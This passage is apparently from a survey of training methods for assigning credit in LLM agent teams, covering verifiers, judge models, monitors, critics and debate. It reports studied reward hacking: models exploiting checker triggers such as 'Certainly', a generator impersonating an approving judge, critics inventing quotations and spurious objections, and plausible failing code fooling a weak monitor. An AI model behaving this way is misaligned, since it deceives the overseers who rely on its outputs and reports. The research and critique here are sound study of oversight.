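Training on verdicts alone makes verdicts more accurate. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to raise the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter verifier from 72.5% to 82.4%. But a verifier that guesses between valid and invalid gets about half its verdicts right, so training also reinforced whatever text came before a lucky guess. Some responses began to repeat phrases or interrupt themselves, and within about five to ten further updates, the model's output often became incoherent. Yang and colleagues added a judge that withholds the reward from such text. The judge doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent description of a nonexistent error still passes.

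*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. It tested 11 models on 888 proofs that experts had annotated in detail. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. The average gap between these two rates across all models was 12.3 percentage points.

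Kong and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward directly, which Shao and colleagues had not done in detail. They trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on both verdicts and agreement with the experts' analysis, then scored only their verdicts on 94 new proofs. The second verifier rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs and accepted 66.1% of the valid ones, while the first rejected 67.3% and accepted 65.5%. This suggests that better reasons lead to better verdicts, but the difference is fewer than five proofs.

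The same remedy seems to work outside mathematics. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In one test case, a user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response people preferred. o3's explanation pointed out that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini's explanation praised the emojis and layout.

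Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for the right choice by a score for how well the model's reasons matched those human annotators had given. Models trained this way recovered 37% of the annotators' reasons, compared with 25% for models trained only on the choice. The score measures agreement with the annotators' list, so it gives no credit for a true reason they left out.

A proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, can check individual steps without human labels. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and the formal language of the proof assistant Lean. If Lean rejected a step, a second model decided whether the mathematics or only the formal syntax was at fault. For proofs with a mathematical error, the steps before the first failure counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect.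 This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps.

The verifier sees only the ordinary language. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps it accepts × share of incorrect steps it rejects) + 0.3 if its overall verdict is right

Suppose the last two of six steps are incorrect and the verifier rejects only the final one. It accepts all of the correct steps and rejects half of the incorrect ones, so it earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A reward for verdicts alone would have given it the full 1. A verifier that can tell a proof is wrong but can't locate the error therefore earns less than one that can. However, the verifier doesn't have to describe the error correctly, so it could still reject an incorrect step for the wrong reason.

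After this training, a four-billion-parameter verifier labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model reached 60.3% when trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. The comparison somewhat favors the new data because the test proofs came from the same procedure as that data, but the new verifier also did better on three of four outside benchmarks.

The labels contain many errors. In a blind audit, another model examined 30 rejected steps from each of the two most common categories of mathematical error and judged 13 in each group to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues believe most of these were correct steps with faulty Lean code that their second model had misclassified. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to reject good arguments that are hard to formalize.

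### Correcting the faulty step: InT

A reference can also show a model what it should have written. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of its own failed solutions together with a complete reference solution, usually from an existing dataset. The model compares the two, finds its first error and writes one replacement step. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that contains the final answer.

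A single model could make the same mistake as the planner in rollout D, which subtracted both the number of multiples of 2 and the number of multiples of 5 from 100. InT would keep the correct counts and replace the subtraction with a step noting that some numbers are multiples of both.

To test the replacements, Yang and colleagues took 334 hard problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They let it continue 32 times from different points:

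| Where the model continued | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just before its error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Just after its error | 0.07% | 29 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Replacing the error made success about 22 times as likely as continuing after it, but removing the error without replacing it made almost no difference. The model may tend to repeat the mistake, or the step it identified as the error may not have been the main obstacle. Either way, most of the benefit came from information in the reference solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the new step helps than that the old step caused the failure.

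The model then learns to imitate its original steps up to the error, followed by the replacement. Yang and colleagues kept only replacements from which at least one of 32 continuations reached the right answer, which left 1,076 problems. They left the successful continuation out of the training data. In a comparison on 235 problems, including it cut the number of problems the model could solve from 202 to 111, probably because it reduced exploration. They then trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers.

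| Benchmark | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | InT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench (40 problems) | 11.7% | 23.5% | 25.6% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 41.6% | 46.5% | 49.8% |
| AMO-Bench, best of 8 attempts | 26.2% | 35.2% | 36.2% |
| Apex Shortlist, best of 8 attempts | 20.8% | 22.7% | 28.2% |

The paper emphasizes a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but reinforcement learning alone accounts for about 12 of them. It also reports an overall average of 28.3 with reinforcement learning alone and 33.7 with InT, but these averages include results on the training problems. On the four benchmarks in the table, the averages are 32.0 and 34.9, so InT added about 3 points. This is still a useful gain, especially since imitating the reference solutions directly before reinforcement learning left the model worse than it had been without any training.

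Like the methods that diagnose failed runs, InT never corrects a false rule that led to the right answer. The filter also tests only whether a replacement can lead to the right answer, not whether it is true. To use InT in a team, a trainer would have to find which agent's message contains the first error. This should be easier with a reference solution than from the log alone.

### Where a reference exists

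These methods need different kinds of reference material, and the more detailed the material, the more of an argument it can test:

| Method | What training requires | What the reference tests |
|---|---|---|
| MALT and MarsRL | The final answer to each problem | Answers and, in MarsRL, verdicts |
| InT | The final answer and a full solution | The first error in a failed solution |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores for proofs and for analyses of proofs | Whole arguments and the criticism of them |
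| LeanPRM | Statements in Lean and a model that can write formal proofs | Individual steps |

Mathematics has plenty of such material, but many practical tasks have little. A team that plans a project or chooses investments has no answer key, and there may be several good plans. Yang and colleagues point out that even DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier needs supervision from people or a larger model. Automatic labels reduced the need for this supervision in the later rounds, but they relied on a verifier and a meta-verifier that had already learned from experts. Where no one can supply a reference, developers often use a judge model's verdict as the reward.

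## Training experiments: credit from a model that reads the reasoning

A judge is a model outside the team, and its verdict serves as a reward. It can score a planner's message before anyone knows whether the team will succeed. In the running example, a judge that can correctly identify when shares may be multiplied could give the sound reason a high score and the false rule a low one, even though both lead to 40.

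The calculation for outcome rewards also works for judges. Suppose half of the plans are sound, and the judge accepts 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the unsound ones. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, sound plans get an average advantage of +0.61, nearly three times the +0.22 from final answers in the earlier example. This advantage depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates. The grader that Taşaltı and colleagues tested accepted altered solutions slightly more often than untouched ones, so training on its verdicts would slightly favor the altered ones.

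Judging a team is also hard, since even the best methods find the exact faulty step in only about half of the failed runs in Who&When. Judges also often rate something other than validity. For example, LLM-MCA, which Zhang describes, has a model read the whole interaction and write an assessment of each agent's contribution.

### A coach that scores every action

*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) presents MAPPA, a method that trains three agents with separate weights. A judge, which the paper calls a coach, scores each action from 0 to 10. The coach sees the agent's role, its input, its output and the result of running its code. It therefore has more information than the agent, which had to write the code before seeing the result.

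This helps most when one agent's mistake shows up in another agent's work. In a data science pipeline, a Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a model on it, and an Analyst uses the model to make predictions. If the Data Engineer forgets to save the prepared test data, the Analyst's program stops with an error. A shared reward would penalize all three agents. The coach can check which files the earlier agents saved and give the low score to the Data Engineer.

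The researchers reduced the reasoning this takes by telling the coach that the Data Engineer is at fault if the test data is missing, and the Modeler is at fault if the model is missing. But the same instructions partly undermine the purpose by giving 2 to 3 points to code that crashed because of an earlier agent's failure, and 4 to 5 points to an agent that tried but wrote faulty code. A blameless Analyst could therefore score lower than a careless one. The paper also defines an action's advantage to include the scores of all later actions, so the Analyst's own bugs lower the Data Engineer's credit too.

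Li, Ren and Yan tested MAPPA on this pipeline and on a mathematics team in which one agent reasons, one runs code and one gives the final answer. The coach received the correct result only when it scored the last agent's final action.

| Test | Model | Untrained team | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (32 problems) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| AMC (32 problems) | Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% |
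| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| Data science (6 tasks) | Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 66.7% |

These gains are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same problems they report results on, and each result comes from one training run. In data science, successes rose from 12 to 16 in 24 attempts. More importantly, the researchers compared MAPPA only with untrained teams, so a shared reward for correct answers might have done just as well. Some of the gain in mathematics may also come from learning to stay within the limit of 4,000 tokens per response, since the Qwen3-4B agents' responses became much shorter.

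With further training, success on classification tasks fell back from 9 of 16 attempts to 7, while success on regression tasks (predicting a number) stayed at 7 of 8. The coach had scored work on regression tasks 0.5 to 1.8 points higher, and Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this bias. That explanation is doubtful because an agent can't choose which kind of task it gets, and a bonus for every action on a task doesn't favor one action over another on average. The agents also succeeded more often at regression from the start, so the higher scores may partly reflect better work.

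### A good strategy with a false premise

The coach's written verdicts are more encouraging than the scores. One Data Engineer listed the columns to process before it created two new ones, so its program would have dropped the new columns without an error message. The coach found the bug and gave the action 6 out of 10.

In another case, an agent had to count the ways to color the line segments in a grid of four squares. It sensibly considered the four inner segments first and then the eight outer ones, but it assumed that the left and right halves were independent, even though they share segments. The coach called the strategy excellent, identified the false assumption and again gave 6 out of 10. A third agent got 8 out of 10 on a geometry problem that it never solved, largely because it had noticed and corrected one of its own mistakes.

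In its comments on the grid problem, the coach evaluated the strategic decision and the tactical rationale separately, which most credit methods can't do. But training used only the single score for the whole message. If that score, a 6, is above average, training reinforces the false premise along with the good strategy. Separate scores for the decision and the rationale would preserve the distinction if training applied each score only to the matching part of the text.

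### One question about progress

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, December 1, 2026) introduces DM-PRM, a method that reduces the judge's task to one yes-or-no question per step. The question is whether the step made progress toward completing the task, given everything that came before it. DM-PRM uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers such questions with a probability instead of text.

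credit of a step = (its probability − mean probability) / standard deviation

new advantage = usual advantage + weight × credit

The mean and standard deviation cover all steps in all rollouts of the same task. Suppose they are 0.15 and 0.20. If the agent needs a potato and opens the fridge, the judge might put the probability of progress at 0.40, which gives a credit of +1.25. An action with no effect might get a probability of 0.06 and a credit of −0.45. Steps still get credits when every rollout fails and GRPO has no successes to compare with failures. In the first round of training, every rollout failed on 9 of 16 tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and on 14 of 16 in WebShop, the shopping site.

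Fan and colleagues trained a single agent with 1.5 billion parameters. They added DM-PRM to GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which builds a graph of the situations the rollouts passed through.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
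| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

DM-PRM's gain over GRPO on ALFWorld is large and appeared in all three training runs. Its gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO are smaller, presumably because those methods already give separate credit to steps. The WebShop results are less certain because most of the test goals also occurred in training. On goals absent from training, DM-PRM reached 77.0% and GRPO 69.2%, with one run each.

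A control experiment shows that the judge's understanding of the task matters. Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that gave credit to any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. After 60 rounds of training, success in familiar rooms was 37% with GRPO alone, 72% with DM-PRM and 11% with the rule. Under the rule, the agent spent more and more steps looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects, which satisfied the rule but didn't help with the task.

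Even sensible judgments can train the wrong behavior if the method compares them with the wrong baseline. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases had an average probability of progress of only 0.08, while searches averaged 0.46 and all steps together averaged 0.20. Comparing each step with the overall average therefore rewards searching and discourages buying, although the agent can't succeed without buying something. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 episodes within three rounds. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases with purchases and searches with searches.

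### Has DM-PRM solved credit assignment?

DM-PRM is a substantial improvement for single agents on tasks like these, and scoring a whole ALFWorld training run cost less than $20. But the title claims much more than the experiments support.

The judge can see each run's outcome in the last line of the log. On ALFWorld, the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in scores, while the kind of step explained 39%. On WebShop, however, the judge partly passes the outcome reward on to individual steps, because its instructions tell it to use the outcome. If the run succeeded, it should treat the product the agent bought as the right one to open. In two attempts at the same task, the purchase scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one.

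The judge also relies heavily on human guidance. For each environment, Fan and colleagues wrote a description of useful steps, such as going to a place the agent hasn't searched yet. Someone would have to write a similar description for a planner's messages, where useful steps are much harder to define.

The most serious limitation for judging arguments is that the judge never sees the agent's reasoning. The log contains only actions and their results, but every token the agent writes in a step gets that step's credit. Suppose the agent opens the fridge because it wrongly thinks the task requires milk, and finds the potato it needs. Training then reinforces the mistaken reason along with the action. Showing the judge the reasoning wouldn't be enough, because the judge is asked about progress, and the planner's false rule does make progress toward 40.

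### Limiting the judge's influence

One precaution against bad judgments is to let the checked answer determine most of the reward. Li and colleagues, who developed CCPO, do this in their other method, SEPO. The Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other. SEPO combines the ratings into one score per agent and calculates each agent's share of the total. An agent's bonus is its share minus its average share across rollouts of the same problem.

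reward after a right answer = 1 + 0.2 × bonus

reward after a wrong answer = −1 − 0.2 × bonus

Suppose the Thinker's score is 0.9 and the Solver's is 0.6, so their shares are 60% and 40%. If each agent's average share is 50%, their bonuses are +0.1 and −0.1. After a right answer, the Thinker gets 1.02 and the Solver 0.98. After a wrong answer, the Thinker gets −1.02 and the Solver −0.98, so the agent with the higher rating gets the larger penalty. This is reasonable if the ratings measure influence on the answer. But if they measure quality, a Thinker with a sound plan is penalized more than the Solver that got the arithmetic wrong.

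The agents' ratings of one another can change a reward by at most 0.2, but this limit doesn't always keep their effect on training small. When all rollouts of a problem succeed, the rewards differ only because of the ratings. If training then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, rewards of 1.02, 1.02, 0.98 and 0.98 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the ratings determine the whole update for that problem.

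Li and colleagues compared SEPO with a shared reward in 15 combinations of models and benchmarks. SEPO did better in six, worse in three and equally well in six, with an average gain of about 0.2 percentage points. The gain may be small because the ratings are not informative enough. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a study of 12 agents, found that peer ratings tracked accuracy better than self-ratings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But the ratings also changed with the order of the answers and with whether raters could see who had written them.

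*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal its author has not yet tested, gives a reviewer more freedom. An answer checker first decides whether a single model's solution earns a reward. The reviewer, a separate model, then reads the chain of thought and marks the steps that contributed to the solution, and only those steps receive the reward. The reviewer can credit the right steps only if they appear in the text, so the author expects training to favor reasoning that shows how the model reached its answer.

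The author also argues that the model gains nothing by gaming the reviewer, because the reviewer divides the reward but can't increase it. This argument fails for two reasons. First, training makes the rewarded tokens more likely even if the total reward stays the same. If the reviewer credits an impressive false rule and overlooks the dull calculation that produced the answer, the model will write more false rules. Second, the simplest version of the proposal rewards every token in a useful step, so the total reward grows when the reviewer marks longer passages as useful.

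The author acknowledges that models might learn to write reasoning that only looks well structured to the reviewer. The author expects training to select against this as long as it doesn't improve the actual reasoning, and calls for careful reward design. To guard against mistaken reviews, the author suggests using several reviewers and training only where they agree. This would help against one reviewer's mistakes, but not against errors that convince them all.

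### Learning from later corrections

A score also discards most of what the other agents wrote. If a later message explains what was wrong with an earlier one, that explanation could show which tokens to discourage. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called OPSD4MAS.

An outside model reads up to four messages that followed a given message and extracts short facts from them, such as corrections and warnings. The agent's own model then calculates the probability of each token in the given message twice, with and without these facts in its context.

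credit of a token = log(probability with the facts) − log(probability without them)

In one run, a team needed two factors of 2,123. A later message pointed out that 13 × 163 is 2,119, not 2,123, and that 11 × 193 is correct. Suppose the token 163 had appeared in an earlier message with a probability of 0.6, and that the correction lowers this to 0.1. The token's credit is then log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. Tokens in the correct steps before it keep roughly the same probability, so their credit is near zero. In principle, scoring each token this way could separate a good decision from a bad argument for it within the same message.

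Later messages contain errors too, so Wang and colleagues filter the facts twice. The first filter ranks a fact highly if rollouts that followed it tended to succeed and rollouts that violated it tended to fail. The second removes one fact at a time and measures how the token probabilities change. It keeps the fact if including that fact mostly makes a message with a positive outcome advantage more likely, or one with a negative advantage less likely.

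The first filter alone is not reliable. In a problem about a sequence that starts with 1, one agent proposed a formula that gives −7/13 for the first term. The first filter gave the formula the highest possible score, and only the second filter rejected it. The filters also made a large difference in training. The table shows average accuracy on AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 for a team built from Qwen3-4B.

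| What training used in addition to GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.6% |
| The later messages as written | 33.2% |
| Extracted facts, unfiltered | 42.6% |
| Facts that passed the first filter | 43.0% |
| Facts that passed both filters | 64.9% |

Learning from the other agents' messages was thus worse than ignoring them until Wang and colleagues added the second filter. The full method averaged 64.3% across all six benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for GRPO. When the researchers inserted selected facts into saved runs and had the solver write a new final answer, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Facts from other problems were less useful, so the content of the facts matters as well.

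However, the second filter would probably discard a correction to the false rule in rollout B. Suppose a critic objects that shares can't always be multiplied. Adding this fact to the context makes the planner's false claim less likely. But the team answered correctly, so the planner's message has a positive advantage, and the filter rejects facts that make such a message less likely. The filter protects training from false criticism, but it also discards true criticism of flawed arguments that led to correct answers, so corrections survive mainly in runs that failed.

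### A monitor that rewarded failing code

A judge without a checked answer to compare against can reward plausible work that fails. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Park, measured how much this happens when the judge is weaker than the agents it scores. Three agents based on Llama 3.1 8B discussed programming tasks in a chat and submitted code. A monitor based on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B read the chat and the code and gave a reward from 0 to 1. Park also ran the code against real tests, but used the results only for evaluation.

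The experiment compared three ways of giving credit to the team's members. In the first, every agent received the monitor's score. In the second, the monitor graded each agent separately. In the third, an agent's credit was the monitor's score minus the score after replacing only that agent's contribution. Park trained each version five times for 240 steps on 200 tasks, along with a single agent for comparison, and tested the trained agents on 50 new tasks.

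| Credit | Monitor's average score | Share of code that passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The monitor's scores barely distinguished working code from broken code. Across 1,000 test attempts, they averaged 0.73 for code that passed and 0.61 for code that failed. In 40.5% of attempts, the code failed but scored at least 0.5, while in only 1.3% it passed but scored below 0.5. One explanation for a score of 0.8 praised the team's "clear understanding of the mathematical concepts" although the code had failed every test.

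Park concludes that counterfactual credit nearly closes the gap because it rewards an agent only for its real effect. But that effect is on the monitor's score, not the test results, so it's unclear why rewarding it should favor working code.

Another possible explanation is the training formula. As Park describes it, the method multiplies each agent's credit by the advantage of the whole run. Suppose a run has an advantage of −1 and an agent's message lowered the monitor's score by 0.1, so its credit is −0.1. Then (−1) × (−0.1) = +0.1, and training reinforces the harmful message. A team trained this way would be worse at raising the monitor's score by any means, including gaming the monitor. This fits the result that the monitor scored that team lower than the other two.

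The lead in working code could also be due to chance, since 0.60 compared with 0.50 for the shared score is a small difference with only five runs each. The project also tested only one pair of models on one type of task. It is therefore good evidence that a weak judge can overrate plausible work, but much weaker evidence that counterfactual credit is a general remedy.

### Why systematic errors do more harm than random ones

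The monitor's errors were mostly in one direction, and a classifier could partly predict from the text of the chat when they would be large. Errors like these are especially harmful for training, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues found in experiments with single models (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an answer checker with errors they had deliberately introduced. The table shows how often the trained models answered new problems correctly.

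| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

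If the checker accepts half of all wrong answers at random, a right answer still earns a reward twice as often as a wrong one. The model can't write anything that makes a random error more likely, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. The model can, however, learn to trigger a systematic error. If the checker accepts any answer containing "Certainly", the model can learn to include the word every time. Every answer then gets the full reward, which no longer favors correct arithmetic.

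Systematic rejections usually do less damage, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still became good at arithmetic.

A false acceptance can stop progress or destroy the skill, depending on the behavior that comes with it. With "Certainly", the model wrote mostly normal solutions that began with that word. With "python", it learned to write Python-like code and then invent the output, which left it worse at arithmetic than before training.

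The checker's initial error rate doesn't reliably predict the results of training. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted approximate answers so that it allowed errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final results were worse. In another experiment, with 51 three-word phrases, the effect of rewarding a phrase depended on how often the model already used it and whether it appeared more in right or wrong answers. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, while rewarding the rarer "let me verify" did almost no harm.

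A judge that consistently accepts a particular false rule makes the same kind of error. Its accuracy on a fixed set of messages may be high if the rule is rare in that set, but training can make the rule common. Anyone who uses a judge as a reward therefore needs to keep checking its verdicts as the messages change.

Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly rescued training that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required one at every second step. When "python" worked only half of the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was nearly normal. Real judges may be inconsistent enough to benefit from this. Rotating among judges with different weaknesses might have a similar effect, as might a critic that points out errors the judge would otherwise miss.

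## Training experiments: credit from an opponent's criticism

A judge often rewards a plausible argument with a false premise because nobody has pointed out the flaw. One remedy is to train a critic that earns a reward whenever the judge rejects the argument. This gives the critic an incentive to find the false premise and explain it.

The critic also has a reason to invent flaws. Suppose again that half of the plans are sound, and that the critic earns 1 if the judge rejects a plan and 0 otherwise. The table starts with the judge's verdicts from the earlier example, where it had no critic, and shows assumed changes to those verdicts for each critic.

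| Critic | Sound plans accepted | Unsound plans accepted | Average advantage of sound plans | Critic's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | +0.61 | – |
| Objects only to real errors | 90% | 10% | +0.80 | 0.50 |
| Objects to everything | 40% | 10% | +0.35 | 0.75 |

Training favors sound plans more strongly with an honest critic than with no critic. But this judge often accepts invented objections, so the critic gets more reward by objecting to everything. The planner then gets a weaker training signal than it would with no critic.

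### Debate and prover-verifier games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training by debate. In this zero-sum game, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Refuting a lie is easier if the opponent can narrow the dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the running example also works. Suppose an agent claims that 30 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It must then say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 20 and 20, so if its figures add up to 30, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong figure, and the agent must split that half of the range and give a count for each part. After at most seven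 splits, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can easily check.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The agents chose which pixels to show a classifier but couldn't change them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Narrowing a dispute tests the disputed claim, but not every reason for it. An agent that reached 40 by the false rule could still win the counting game, because 40 is the true count.

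Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a prover to solve grade-school mathematics problems and a smaller verifier to predict whether its answers were right. The prover received the most reward for convincing the verifier of right answers in its helpful role and wrong answers in its sneaky role. The verifier became harder to fool over several rounds, while the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

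The helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to give right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to reduce this loss of accuracy by having a separate model solve the problem and training another to explain the solver's answer. In both games, however, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so the verifier learns to accept a solution that reaches 40 by the false rule.

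### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The most informative recent experiment is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles. As the generator, it solves a competition-style mathematics problem. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the final answer is right. The judge's weights never change, and it votes eight times on each solution:

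generator's reward = r, the share of votes in its favor

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes favor the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic loses reward if its critique exceeds a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 in different runs. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

Earlier work trained debaters with a different aim. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a method that made judges significantly more accurate, which previous attempts had not done. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions, so the training couldn't show whether a model would choose better answers itself.

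To detect when the generator was fooling the judge, Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one that guesses. If the judge accepts a right answers and c wrong ones, and rejects b wrong answers and d right ones, then:

correlation = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

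Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.58. If the generator then becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, the generator's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96, but the correlation falls to 0.24.

This is roughly what happened without a critic. The table shows accuracy on problems held out of training.

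| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Checked answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with checked answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because someone who relies on a judge for lack of known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

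Some of this stability could come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to the generator's solutions. But slower training alone wouldn't explain the higher peak, so the critic probably helped.

Without a critic, the generator learned to write text that impersonated the judge or an approving opponent. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. In one problem, nine letters arrive during the day and a secretary types them from the top of a pile. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The generator assumed that letter 9 was still to come and would be typed first, which gives 128. It filled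 the rest of its solution with remarks from an imaginary judge and critic who found no flaws, and the real judge accepted the answer.

### What the critic learned

Some critiques did what Irving and colleagues had hoped. In one problem, the generator had to minimize an expression in three positive numbers, which it treated as the roots of a cubic equation. It checked a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for three real roots. The critic pointed out that the cubic had only one real root at the value the generator chose, so the supposed minimum was impossible. The judge rejected the answer.

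Other critiques were much worse. Early in training, the critic often accepted a solution as correct, but later it rarely did. It also learned to quibble over wording, for example over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Although the standard instructions told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, the critic behaved the same way as one told to make the strongest case against every solution.

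In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give convincing wrong answers. Training with rewards led it to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a generator with normal instructions.

The critic's behavior matters less if the critic won't be used after training. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they would keep only the generator's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth, and they accept that it may lie. Many pipelines, though, keep a verifier agent whose messages other agents act on, and a critic trained this way would be a poor choice for that role.

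### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The generator fooled this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critic helped more, bringing final accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with a critic. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts had stayed accurate without it.

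The judge's verdicts were more reliable even though the messages were often dishonest. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with accusations and text in capital letters. An extra round can therefore make the credit for the original answer more accurate without making the later messages sounder.

A separate test suggests that the judge limits what a critic can learn. Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, this time using known answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly accurately, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

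### Spurious criticism and how to limit it

In early runs without word limits, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the generator's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong answers earn almost the same reward, and the generator has little to learn from. Keeping critiques short prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

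They contrast their results with those of a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse.

These two outcomes are compatible. In the table at the start of this section, sound plans have a positive advantage even when the critic objects to everything, because the judge still accepts them more often than unsound ones. The same applies to right and wrong answers. The generator can keep improving as long as this gap in acceptance rates remains.

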